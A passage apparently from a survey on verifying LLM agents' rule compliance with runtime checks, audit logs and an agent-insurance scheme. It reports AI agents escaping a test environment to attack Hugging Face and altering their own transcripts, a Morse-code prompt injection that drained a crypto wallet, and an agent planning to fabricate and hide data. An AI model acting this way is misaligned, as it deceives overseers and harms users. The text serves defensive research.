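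The method is of little use for an agent that plans during the run. Such an agent's graph is little more than one node for the model, with arrows to every tool and back. That graph permits every order of calls, so the test would find a forbidden path for almost any rule about order, even if the agent never takes that path. *Agentproof* presents its checks as a complement to runtime checks.

### AgentSpec: choosing a response

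A rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The money goes through if Bob is the user's son, but the agent has to wait for approval if it has picked a new colleague with the same name. A rule can also stop the run, substitute an action chosen in advance, or make the model reconsider.

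The researchers tested AgentSpec on code execution, household tasks and a driving simulator. Without rules, the household agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but it also completed fewer of the safe tasks (54.26%, down from 58.62%). In driving, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. The checks took only milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in these same benchmarks, so an unfamiliar hazard would be a harder test.

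The rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code for risky requests, and the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. A rule that stopped the run instead of asking would have blocked all 58. Rules can also be too broad. When a model wrote the household rules, one banned pouring altogether, which would stop the agent from watering a plant.

### ProbGuard: warnings before a violation

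Some dangers build up through steps that are each permitted. A household robot may turn on the stove and may leave the kitchen, but it shouldn't stay away for ten minutes while the stove is on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates this kind of risk in advance.

ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of these facts followed another in recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%. A program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state. The monitor intervenes if that chance is below a chosen threshold.

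The researchers tried two responses on household tasks, either stopping the run or adding a warning to the agent's prompt and letting it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

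At a threshold of 0.9, warning the agent preserved far more tasks than stopping it, but let more unsafe runs through because the agent could ignore the warning. Warning at 0.9 still preserved more tasks and let fewer unsafe runs through than stopping at 0.5. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent should get a chance to choose a different action.

Even so, the warned agent completed fewer tasks than the unmonitored one. The two figures for the unmonitored agent add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so unsafe runs apparently didn't count as completed. If that is right, the monitor prevented a lot of harm but reduced the number of tasks done properly.

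False alarms may explain part of the loss. In separate tests on a driving system that doesn't use a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it flagged 75% of safe scenarios at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 30 runs per task, although they calculated that a formal guarantee would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

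### Agent-C: refusing a call and generating another

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a solver to check each call against rules about the order of actions and the state of the database. For example, before the agent cancels a shop order, it must have looked up the customer successfully, the order must belong to that customer and still be pending, and the trace must contain a confirmation.

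Let T be the trace so far, a the proposed call and φ the specification. Agent-C allows the call if there is some continuation S, possibly empty, for which the whole run satisfies φ:

`T · a · S ⊨ φ`

Here · joins pieces of a trace and ⊨ means "satisfies". No later action can repair a cancellation made without prior confirmation, so no such S exists and Agent-C blocks the call. If a rule instead requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent can still close it. The solver checks again when the agent tries to finish, and the run ends with an error if the file is still open. Agent-C can detect the omission but can't make the agent close the file.

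When Agent-C blocks a call, it asks the model for another. With an open-weight model, it discards the rejected part of the output and generates again from that point. Providers of closed models such as GPT-5 don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C sends those models the whole prompt again. After several failures, it adds an error message to the prompt. It never supplies a permitted action, so the model has to find one.

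Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, so the 100% conformance they report follows from the design, as long as the rules and records are right. The record of customer confirmation is a weak point. The agent creates it by calling a special tool named `action_confirmed`, so the solver can prove that the agent recorded a confirmation but not that the customer gave it.

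### The safe success rate

The safe success rate counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. For run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it broke at least one rule and 0 otherwise. Over n runs,

`success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ`

`safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)`

The difference between them is the unsafe success rate.

Suppose 100 customers each want a booking that the rules allow. Without a check, the agent completes 70 bookings but breaks a rule in 20 of them, for instance by charging a card without asking. A check stops those 20 runs but also wrongly stops 3 good ones.

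| | Completed | Completed safely | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 70 | 50 | 50% |
| Check, and the agent gives up after a refusal | 47 | 47 | 47% |
| Check, and the agent recovers in 14 of the 23 stopped runs | 61 | 61 | 61% |

The check eliminates unsafe bookings in both cases, but more customers are served properly only if the agent can recover. Without recovery, even a check that made no mistakes would leave the share of customers served properly at 50%.

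Tasks where the agent should refuse are an exception. If the check blocks an improper cancellation, the database stays correct and the agent needs to do nothing more to pass. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small fixed checks on a call's arguments and the database improved both safety and task success, because they prevented wrong changes that the agent could not have undone. This effect could be large on τ-bench's airline tasks, since an agent passes many of them by leaving the database unchanged.

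### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that blocking is not enough. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, using three set-ups and a total of 2,970 runs. In the first set-up, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and checked its own proposals, but only one of these set-ups included the policy rules in the checking instructions. After a refusal, the model received an explanation and could try again. If the check refused three proposals in a row, the last one ran anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

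The table gives the success rate followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and domain | No check | Check without policy | Check with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

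In the study, checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Safe completion was already low without checks, at 0% to 2.6%, and overall success barely changed when the researchers added them. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, checks raised safe completion by 4 to 5 percentage points. The clearest drawback was that agents with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

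The 94.1% interception rate applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail. In 93.7% of that model's retail runs, the audit found identifying details or other data that the agent had made up or had no source for. But the checker had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity, so it was unlikely to stop an agent that searched with invented details. The interception rate therefore probably leaves out many of these violations. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule to check whether each identifier in a call appeared earlier in the session, but they didn't test it.

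The study attributes the low safe success mainly to agents failing to recover after a refusal, but its figures only partly support this. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the checker refused a call and no tool error occurred, and 21.3% of those with neither a refusal nor a tool error. Because these models rarely completed tasks even without either problem, the study provides little evidence of how well a capable agent recovers.

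The audit may also have been too strict. The study's example of a safe recovery is a run in which a customer insists they booked a basic economy ticket ten hours ago. The reservation record contradicts this, the checker blocks the refund, and the agent explains the rule and hands the case to a human. The run comes from GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks with the policy check, where the reported safe success rate is 0.0%. If it was one of the counted runs, the audit must have marked it as a violation.

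### Why Agent-C's results look better

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its "utility" from 66.1% to 70.6%. Utility counts only tasks completed within the policy, so overall completion may not have risen. The results for ordinary airline and retail tasks are more informative than these averages. The table includes AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a separate model that checks calls against the written policy.

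| Agent model and check | Safe success, airline | Safe success, retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no check | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 42.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no check | 17.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 38.7% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 35.8% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 improved by two or three tasks in each domain. Qwen3-32B improved much more, but its airline score with Agent-C is still slightly below the 38% that an agent gets for doing nothing. The retail result is stronger evidence, because an agent that does nothing rarely passes those tasks.

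Giving the agent another chance does not seem enough to explain Agent-C's success, because the agents in Sah and colleagues' study also got one, along with a reason for the refusal. All three checks in the table returned an error message and let the agent continue, yet their results differed. AgentSpec and Agent-C more than doubled Qwen3-32B's safe success on airline tasks, while DynaGuard left it unchanged there and cut it by more than half on retail tasks. The accuracy of the check therefore seems to matter a lot. A checker that often refuses proper calls uses up the agent's attempts without steering it towards a permitted action.

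Agent-C can regenerate a call from the rejected part, but in one comparison it achieved most of its gain without doing so. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, safe success in retail was 11.3% without a check, 36.5% when Agent-C simply prompted the model again, and 42.1% when it regenerated from the rejected part.

The two studies also apply different standards. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance to the policies that Agent-C enforces, and their published rule for customer lookups accepts any email address, whoever supplied it. Sah and colleagues' audit would count an invented address as a violation. The same run could therefore count as safe in one study and unsafe in the other, so the gap between their safe success rates can't be attributed to the checks alone.

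### How much evidence there is

Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest rating for certainty, meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The finding rests on one study that nobody has independently replicated. The evidence for Agent-C is also weak, since it comes from the team that built the system. Both studies used τ-bench with simulated customers. The newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Current models may be better at finding a permitted route after a refusal, and perhaps at finding a forbidden one that the rules don't cover.

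A more decisive experiment would keep the model, the rules and the audit the same and vary only the harness's response to a detected violation: stopping the run, refusing without a reason, refusing with a reason, or suggesting a permitted action. ProbGuard's comparison of stopping and warning comes closest, but it covers one old model doing household tasks. Until someone runs such an experiment on work like the airline's, a company that adds a check should measure its own safe success rate before and after, because violations could fall while the number of customers it serves properly also falls.

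## Which kinds of misbehaviour can a record of actions prove?

Any check that runs before an action will miss some violations, and someone then has to establish from the trace what the agent did wrong. We assume for now that the trace is true and complete, meaning that it includes every fact the rule depends on. Securing such a record is a separate problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains.

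One bad run disproves the claim that an agent always complies, but no finite number of good runs can prove it, even if they are recorded perfectly, because the next run could be the first bad one. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one kind of leak in 80 runs and found none. At 95% confidence, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The result is also weak evidence about the provider's next model.

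### Violations with a witness

For some rules, a finite piece of the trace is enough to prove a violation. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a safety property as one where every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols, if a trace violates φ, it has a finite beginning m such that

`m · s ⊭ φ for every continuation s`

in the notation used for Agent-C, with ⊭ for "does not satisfy". The beginning m is a witness. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the rule need not concern anything dangerous.

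"No cancellation before confirmation" is a safety property. Suppose the airline's agent looks up the customer, looks up her reservation and then calls `cancel_reservation` without asking her. Those three lines are a witness. Even if she says yes a minute later, the agent has broken the rule, because her confirmation had to come first. Agent-C prevents violations by blocking any call that would complete a witness.

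This witness has to include every line up to the cancellation, because proving that no confirmation came before it takes a record without gaps. For a rule that a single action can break, such as "never refund more than $500", one authentic line recording a $600 refund would be enough.

A record can also prove misbehaviour when each step in it is permitted on its own. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user's consent limited how much it could disclose in total. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent exceeded the limit through disclosures that each passed the check on single actions. Screening each action against the purpose of the task still left violations in 20 of 60 runs. A check that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs.

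### Promises without a deadline

"The airline eventually pays the refund" has no witness. However long the customer has waited, the airline could still pay tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of rule a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning m has some continuation s that satisfies the rule:

`m · s ⊨ φ for some continuation s`

A deadline makes the violation provable. If the airline must pay within seven days of the cancellation, a trace that runs past the seventh day without a payment proves the airline broke the rule, because no later payment can meet the deadline. The trace needs reliable timestamps and has to cover the days after the conversation ended, so it must include records from the payment system as well as the agent's run.

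In the finite-trace logic used for the cancellation rule, such a deadline falls at the last line of the trace, which is too early for a refund that a bank processes days later.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. Read strictly, "The agent does not cancel until the customer says yes" forbids an early cancellation and requires the customer to say yes eventually. The formula for the cancellation rule omits the second requirement, since it allows runs in which the agent never cancels. Anyone writing a rule can separate the two parts this way and set a deadline for whatever must eventually happen.

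The table applies these distinctions to single refunds and to all of an agent's runs, including future ones.

| Claim | Can a finite record disprove it? | Can a finite record prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The airline eventually pays this refund | no | yes, once it has paid |
| The airline pays this refund within seven days | yes | yes |
| The airline eventually pays every refund | no | no |
| The airline pays every refund within seven days | yes, with one late refund | no |
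| The agent never cancels without confirmation | yes, with one bad run | no |

Promises about averages cause a similar difficulty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses a promise about the mean response time over all of a system's runs. If an airline promises that refunds take seven days on average, no finite number of slow refunds disproves this, because enough quick ones could later bring the average down. The promise can be checked if it names a period, such as each calendar month, or limits the time for each refund.

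### Comparing runs

An average describes a set of runs rather than any single run. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about sets of runs a hyperproperty. An ordinary rule allows or forbids each trace on its own, and an agent complies if all its traces are allowed. Under a hyperproperty, whether a trace is acceptable can depend on the agent's other runs.

Some misbehaviour, such as unequal treatment, may be visible only when runs are compared. Suppose two customers with the same kind of ticket make the same request, and the agent waives a fee for only one of them. If the policy lets the agent charge or waive the fee, each run complies on its own, but together they break a rule that equal cases get equal treatment.

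Some leaks can be proved only with traces from more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret in k parts and must never output all of them across its runs. An agent could break such a rule by disclosing a different quarter of a card number in each of four conversations. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if any violation can be proved with at most k traces, so the fee rule is 2-safety and the card rule is 4-safety.

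They also prove that a verifier can check any k-safety rule by treating k runs as one. For the fee rule, the verifier combines two runs into one trace, with each line holding one event from each. "If the requests match, the fees match" is then an ordinary safety property of the combined trace.

### A secret ceiling of $400 or $600

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used camera listed at $700. She tells the agent the most she will pay, which it must not reveal to the seller.

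The crudest leak, in which an agent states a secret outright, is visible in a single trace. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) describe a car-selling agent that answers "$12,000" when asked for the owner's minimum price. Their benchmark detects such leaks by searching the conversation for each secret and a list of alternative wordings.

An agent can also leak the ceiling without ever stating it. Suppose it always opens at 70% of the ceiling:

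| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, instructions and seller's messages | identical | identical |
| Secret ceiling | $400 | $600 |
| Opening offer | $280 | $420 |

Both offers are below the ceiling and look reasonable. But a seller who has dealt with this agent often enough to learn the pattern can divide the offer by 0.7 to find the ceiling. If the agent always acts the same way on the same input, the two runs together prove that its offer depends on the ceiling.

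Neither run alone proves this. An innocent agent that always opens at $280, whatever the ceiling, would also produce run A, and one that always opens at $420 would also produce run B. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind, whatever model or method it uses. A verifier therefore has to compare runs or accept false alarms. They examined the published designs of six protective systems, and none compares runs.

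The policy determines whether the dependence counts as misconduct. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, tells buyers to use their private limit when they choose a first offer, so an agent that does this is following its instructions. Some dependence is also unavoidable, because an agent that always opened at $280 would overbid for a user whose limit is $200.

Pandey and colleagues handle this by writing the permitted dependence into the rule. Let c be the ceiling, D(c) whatever the policy lets the offer reveal about it, and x everything else the agent received. For any two runs,

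`if x = x′ and D(c) = D(c′), then offer = offer′`

Let D(c) be the answer to "is the ceiling at least $280?" The answer is yes for ceilings of $400 and $600, so the agent must make the same offer for both, and offers of $280 and $420 break the rule. The answer is no for a ceiling of $200, so the agent may offer less. If the policy let the offer reveal the ceiling itself, D(400) and D(600) would differ, and the two offers would not prove a violation.

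The rule also has to cover enough of the agent's behaviour. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), simulated buyers all open at roughly 25–30% of the list price, whatever their budgets. In one example, a buyer with a budget of $38.37 opened at $10.45 and one with $17.64 opened at $9.95. The selling agent still identified which buyer could pay most, because only that buyer kept raising its offer. These buyers would satisfy a rule about opening offers, but their later offers would still reveal how their budgets rank.

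A shopping agent can reveal the most its user would pay even if nobody gives it a number. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a separate model read shopping conversations and estimated each buyer's limit. When the buying agent had only a verbal description of its user, the estimates tracked the intended limit almost one for one. When it had a numeric budget instead, the estimates were closer to the average for all buyers, so the leak was weaker.

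Language models can detect this kind of violation if they see both runs. Pandey and colleagues tested nine models on a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offered one time if a busy period was an ordinary meeting and a different time if it was a confidential interview. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the offer in 30 trials. The ninth blocked it in three trials, and also blocked a harmless version in one. When the models saw both runs, eight detected the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials. These counts don't show how often the models would flag a harmless pair.

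Ordinary records rarely contain two deals that differ only in the user's price ceiling, because a real user has one ceiling and the sellers, listings and dates vary from deal to deal. To get such a matched pair, someone who controls the agent has to run it again with only the ceiling changed. The comparison shows how the agent behaves in general, but it does not prove that a particular user paid too much.

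This may be easier to prevent than to detect. Until the agent has made its opening offer, the harness could tell it only the one fact about the ceiling that the policy lets the offer reveal. The drawback is that the agent can't use the ceiling itself to choose a better opening.

### When the agent acts partly at random

Language-model agents usually choose their output partly at random. The same agent might open at $280 today and $420 tomorrow with the same ceiling, so one pair of differing offers no longer proves that the ceiling affected them. The rule must instead require that, with everything else equal, each opening offer is as likely with a ceiling of $400 as with $600. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle with certainty whether the rule holds for every possible agent. A statistical test can still show that chance is an implausible explanation for a difference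 in offers.

Suppose a tester runs the agent five times with each ceiling, in random order and with a fresh session each time:

| Secret ceiling | Opening offers |
|---|---|
| $400 | $265, $280, $290, $300, $310 |
| $600 | $330, $345, $360, $390, $420 |

The five highest offers all came with the higher ceiling. If the ceiling made no difference, every way of dividing the ten offers into two groups of five would be equally likely. The number of ways is

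`10! / (5! × 5!) = 252`

and only one of them puts the five highest offers under $600. The probability of this result by chance is therefore 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. With a single run for each ceiling, the higher offer would go with the higher ceiling half the time by chance. Offers that overlapped more would call for more runs.

A low probability does not prove misbehaviour if the tester measures the wrong thing. Pandey and colleagues at first found a statistically significant leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scheduling, which persisted when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds. When they read the raw output, they saw that the model had offered identical times in both conditions. Their program had counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasings, so they withdrew the finding. A tester should decide before the runs which behaviour the policy covers, and read some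 of the output before accusing anyone.

### What the agent did and what it meant to do

A record of actions proves what an agent did but not why. Hua and colleagues discuss an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent its entire holding of about 52 million crypto tokens to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320. The agent's operator put the loss at about $450,000. If there had been a cap on payments, the amount alone would have proved a violation, but not whether the agent made an error or meant to give everything away.

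Many rules can be broken without intent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes using the law of agency as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, instead of governing software through incentives and penalties as if it were a human agent. A limit on the agent's authority fits this approach well, because the action alone shows whether the agent exceeded it. In the Air Canada case, too, the tribunal found negligence, which doesn't require an intention to mislead.

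Intent still matters for deciding what to fix, since a provider would respond differently to an arithmetic error than to deliberate deception. Sometimes the agent's own text provides evidence of intent. Hua and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's training in which an agent wrote a summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and hiding this from the user. Such a text is good evidence of a plan, but its absence is much weaker evidence that there was none, because an agent doesn't have to write down its reasons.

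### Agreed interpretations and structured approvals

Even a trace that contains all the relevant text may not show whether an agent broke a subjective policy. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, the agent published a critical article about him, which he called a "hit piece". Of the nine incidents Hua and colleagues examined, this is the only one they classify as entirely unsuitable for their checks. A log could preserve the whole article, but someone would still have to judge whether it was defamatory.

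Even rules that contain a number can need interpretation. One rule in the tests requires an agent to change strategy after more than three identical calls, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop. The check for this rule counted every identical call, so it flagged an agent that had reread a list of labels while adding new ones. The models that labelled the runs did not mark this as a violation.

The parties can avoid such disputes by agreeing on an interpretation beforehand. For example, they could count only repeated calls with no change in between. This rule would clear the agent that was adding labels but still catch one that listed the same files four times when nothing had changed. Agreeing on the rule makes it objective but not necessarily good, since an agent stuck in a loop could evade the rule by making a trivial change each time.

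**Structured approvals**, which record the exact call a customer agreed to, can prevent similar disputes about consent. On airline and retail tasks, Hua and colleagues' checks detected 49 of 274 runs with violations from the original records, and 164 after the researchers changed the harness to record approvals and the customer's reason for cancelling. Most of the added detections used the approval records. Across all three benchmarks in the study, detection rose from 63.6% to 79.8% of runs with violations, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4% of clean runs. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three language models, which agreed with people on 27 of 30 sampled airline and retail runs.

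Better records did not remove the need for judgement. In 81 of the airline and retail runs that the checks still missed, the question was whether the agent's statements were based on information from the customer or from its tools. A customer's approval proves that she agreed to a particular tool call, but it doesn't prove that she understood it.

### Who is responsible

Nian and colleagues distinguish between whether anyone broke a rule and who was responsible. In one of their examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, it doesn't show that A started the task. A complete log would show the order of events, but the order doesn't establish which event caused the disclosure.

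Text from outsiders makes it harder to assign blame from a record of actions. Foster points out that an agent uses the same mechanism to interpret web pages, emails and its user's instructions. Hua and colleagues describe an incident in which an attacker got the chatbot Grok to decode a Morse code message and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot then sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. If Bankrbot had a payment cap below that amount, a record of the transfer would prove that it exceeded the cap, but would not show how to divide the blame between the attacker, the two systems and whoever designed their permissions.

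A tester can also rerun the agent without the outsider's text and keep everything else the same. If the improper payments stop, the text contributed to them, although the tester again needs many runs if the agent is randomised. Even then, the comparison doesn't show who should have prevented the payments. Foster notes that when several agents are involved, automatic methods still can't reliably identify the responsible agent and the decisive mistake, even with frontier models.

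Better records make the tracing easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. When several agents work together, it assigns responsibility for keeping their records coherent to the operator of the software that coordinates them.

The parties can also agree in advance who will bear a loss, whatever caused it. Under the scheme Hua and colleagues propose, the provider pays for a broken promise even if the user tricked the agent into breaking it. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools quoted to customers. Under such an agreement, a customer doesn't have to prove why the agent failed, but the provider still has to find the cause if it wants to fix the weakness or recover its money from an attacker.

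## How is evidence of misbehaviour secured and judged?

A provider usually keeps its agent's traces, so a customer who disputes a charge has to get the evidence from the company she is accusing. The company, and sometimes the agent, could change or lose the record. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Hua and colleagues cite its finding that some agents researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

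Good evidence is of limited use without a way to obtain compensation. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. After the Replit agent deleted a live database, the customer's refund depended on the goodwill of Replit's chief executive.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Engineers faced the same problem before AI agents existed, in networks whose machines belong to different organisations. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other machine can request the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software. If the reference copy sends a different message, the log proves the fault. The log can also show that an accused machine behaved correctly.

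This works only if nobody can secretly rewrite a log. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint, so the latest one covers the whole history. Hua and colleagues compute it as

`hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ))`

where Tₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The starting value h₀ comes from the session's identifier.

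Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, but simple arithmetic shows the principle. Suppose a travel-booking agent must never make a single payment above $500, and it makes three payments. The fingerprint starts at 17. Each payment produces a new fingerprint, which is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the payment in dollars, and dividing by 997.

| Record | True payment | Fingerprint | Payment in the altered log | Fingerprint |
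|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $214 | 741 | $214 | 741 |
| 2 | $600 | 640 | $500 | 540 |
| 3 | $35 | 932 | $35 | 823 |

After each record, the harness signs the new fingerprint and sends it to the traveller. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the provider later changes the $600 payment to $500 to hide the violation, the log's final fingerprint becomes 823, but the traveller holds a signed 932. She can therefore show that the log has changed, even if she kept no copy of the payments.

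This simple arithmetic is easy to cheat. If the provider also changes the third payment from $35 to $144, the log ends in 932 again. With a proper hash function, nobody can practically find a substitute record with the same fingerprint.

A chained log can't show that a record was true when the machine wrote it. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The log also can't prove that a machine ignored a message, because the reply may only be late. PeerReview therefore treats a silent machine as "suspected" until it answers, and as "exposed" only when another machine has proof against it.

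PeerReview's replay also requires correct software to respond the same way to the same messages every time. Language-model agents usually don't, so newer systems check recorded actions against rules or save everything that affected the model's output.

### From a promise to a payout

Hua and colleagues use a chained log in a scheme they call verifiable agent insurance. Suppose the provider of the trip-booking agent promises $600 to any traveller whose agent makes a payment above $500. A claim would work like this:

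1. The provider chooses a predicate φ, a small program that checks a trace for one kind of violation, and sets its parameters θ, which here are the payment tools and the $500 cap. It deposits a reserve of at least $600 in a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain (a public ledger whose past entries nobody can practically change). The smart contract also stores fingerprints of φ and θ, so the provider can't weaken the promise later.
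2. When a session begins, the provider registers the traveller's payment address and a public key for checking the session's signatures.
3. The harness records each tool call, its result and any approval. After each record, it sends the traveller a signed checkpoint with the session's identifier, the number of records and the latest fingerprint. By default, it also publishes a fingerprint on the blockchain after every ten records or 30 seconds. The trace itself stays with the provider because it may contain private data.
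4. If the traveller notices a violation, she files a claim with her newest checkpoint and posts a bond. The smart contract sets $600 aside.
5. The provider has three days to send the trace and parameters to an independent verifier. The verifier recomputes the fingerprints, compares them with the published ones and with the traveller's checkpoint, and runs φ on the trace.
6. If the verifier finds a violation, the smart contract pays the traveller $600 and returns her bond. If not, the $600 goes back to the reserve and the provider gets the bond.

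The bond discourages people from filing unfounded claims in the hope that the provider won't respond. With a payout p and a bond b, filing a claim is profitable on average if the chance of winning exceeds b/(p + b). For a payout of $600 and a bond of $100, that threshold is one in seven. A larger bond would deter more unfounded claims, but also some valid ones from users who aren't sure they can win.

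The verifier also rules against the provider if the trace arrives late or doesn't match the fingerprints, so a payout doesn't always mean that the agent broke its promise. Without this rule, a provider could avoid paying by losing the evidence.

The harness writes the record of a tool call only after the call returns, so a dishonest provider could run a call and never sign a record of it. To prevent this, before running each call, the harness signs a fingerprint of the call and its arguments and waits for the traveller's software to verify and store the signature.

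The researchers tested the scheme by filing 16 claims on a public blockchain. Two concerned a file that an agent had written outside its permitted folder. The provider had deleted the record of this from the trace before publishing any fingerprints, so the fingerprints matched the altered trace. Of the two users, only the one who had kept a signed checkpoint won, so in this test the user's own evidence mattered more than the blockchain.

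Recording with signed checkpoints added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call, and the scheme's blockchain fees came to less than a cent per session.

### How many violations the checks found

The overall detection rates that Hua and colleagues report, 63.6% with the original records and 79.8% with structured ones, hide a wide spread between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected, original records | Detected, structured records | False alarms, original | False alarms, structured |
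|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | not retested | 16 of 194 | not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, often to make it send them money or private data. A list of permitted recipients catches most of these attacks. The airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench are closer to ordinary customer service, and ClawsBench covers office work. When AgentDojo is excluded, the detection rate was 18.4% with the original records and 59.2% with structured ones. A company whose agent deals with customers should expect results closer to these rates.

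τ³-bench's own checks were too coarse to provide the labels for this test, partly because a failed check doesn't identify every rule the agent broke. Three models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) therefore labelled the runs in τ³-bench and ClawsBench by majority vote.

To check these labels, two people labelled 30 runs from each benchmark and settled their disagreements. On the ClawsBench sample, the models agreed with the people on 24 of the 30 runs, but found only one of the five violations the people found. The models' labels probably miss other violations, so some of the checks' alarms counted as false may be correct. The people judged one of the five ClawsBench runs with such alarms to be a violation.

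A payout depends on which promise the agent broke, so it also matters whether a check finds the right violation. In 44 of the 49 runs detected on τ³-bench with the original records, the checks flagged a rule that the models had also marked.

Of the 22 false alarms, 15 occurred because permission appeared only in ordinary language. In one run, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message. The check flagged the email because the address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients. Under the insurance scheme, this user could have claimed a payout for an email they had asked for.

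The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous rules. In one airline task, a customer moved five bookings from business to economy class, which includes fewer free bags. The policy doesn't specify what happens to bags already on a booking, but the check required the agent to charge for the extra ones.

### What the insurance scheme takes on trust

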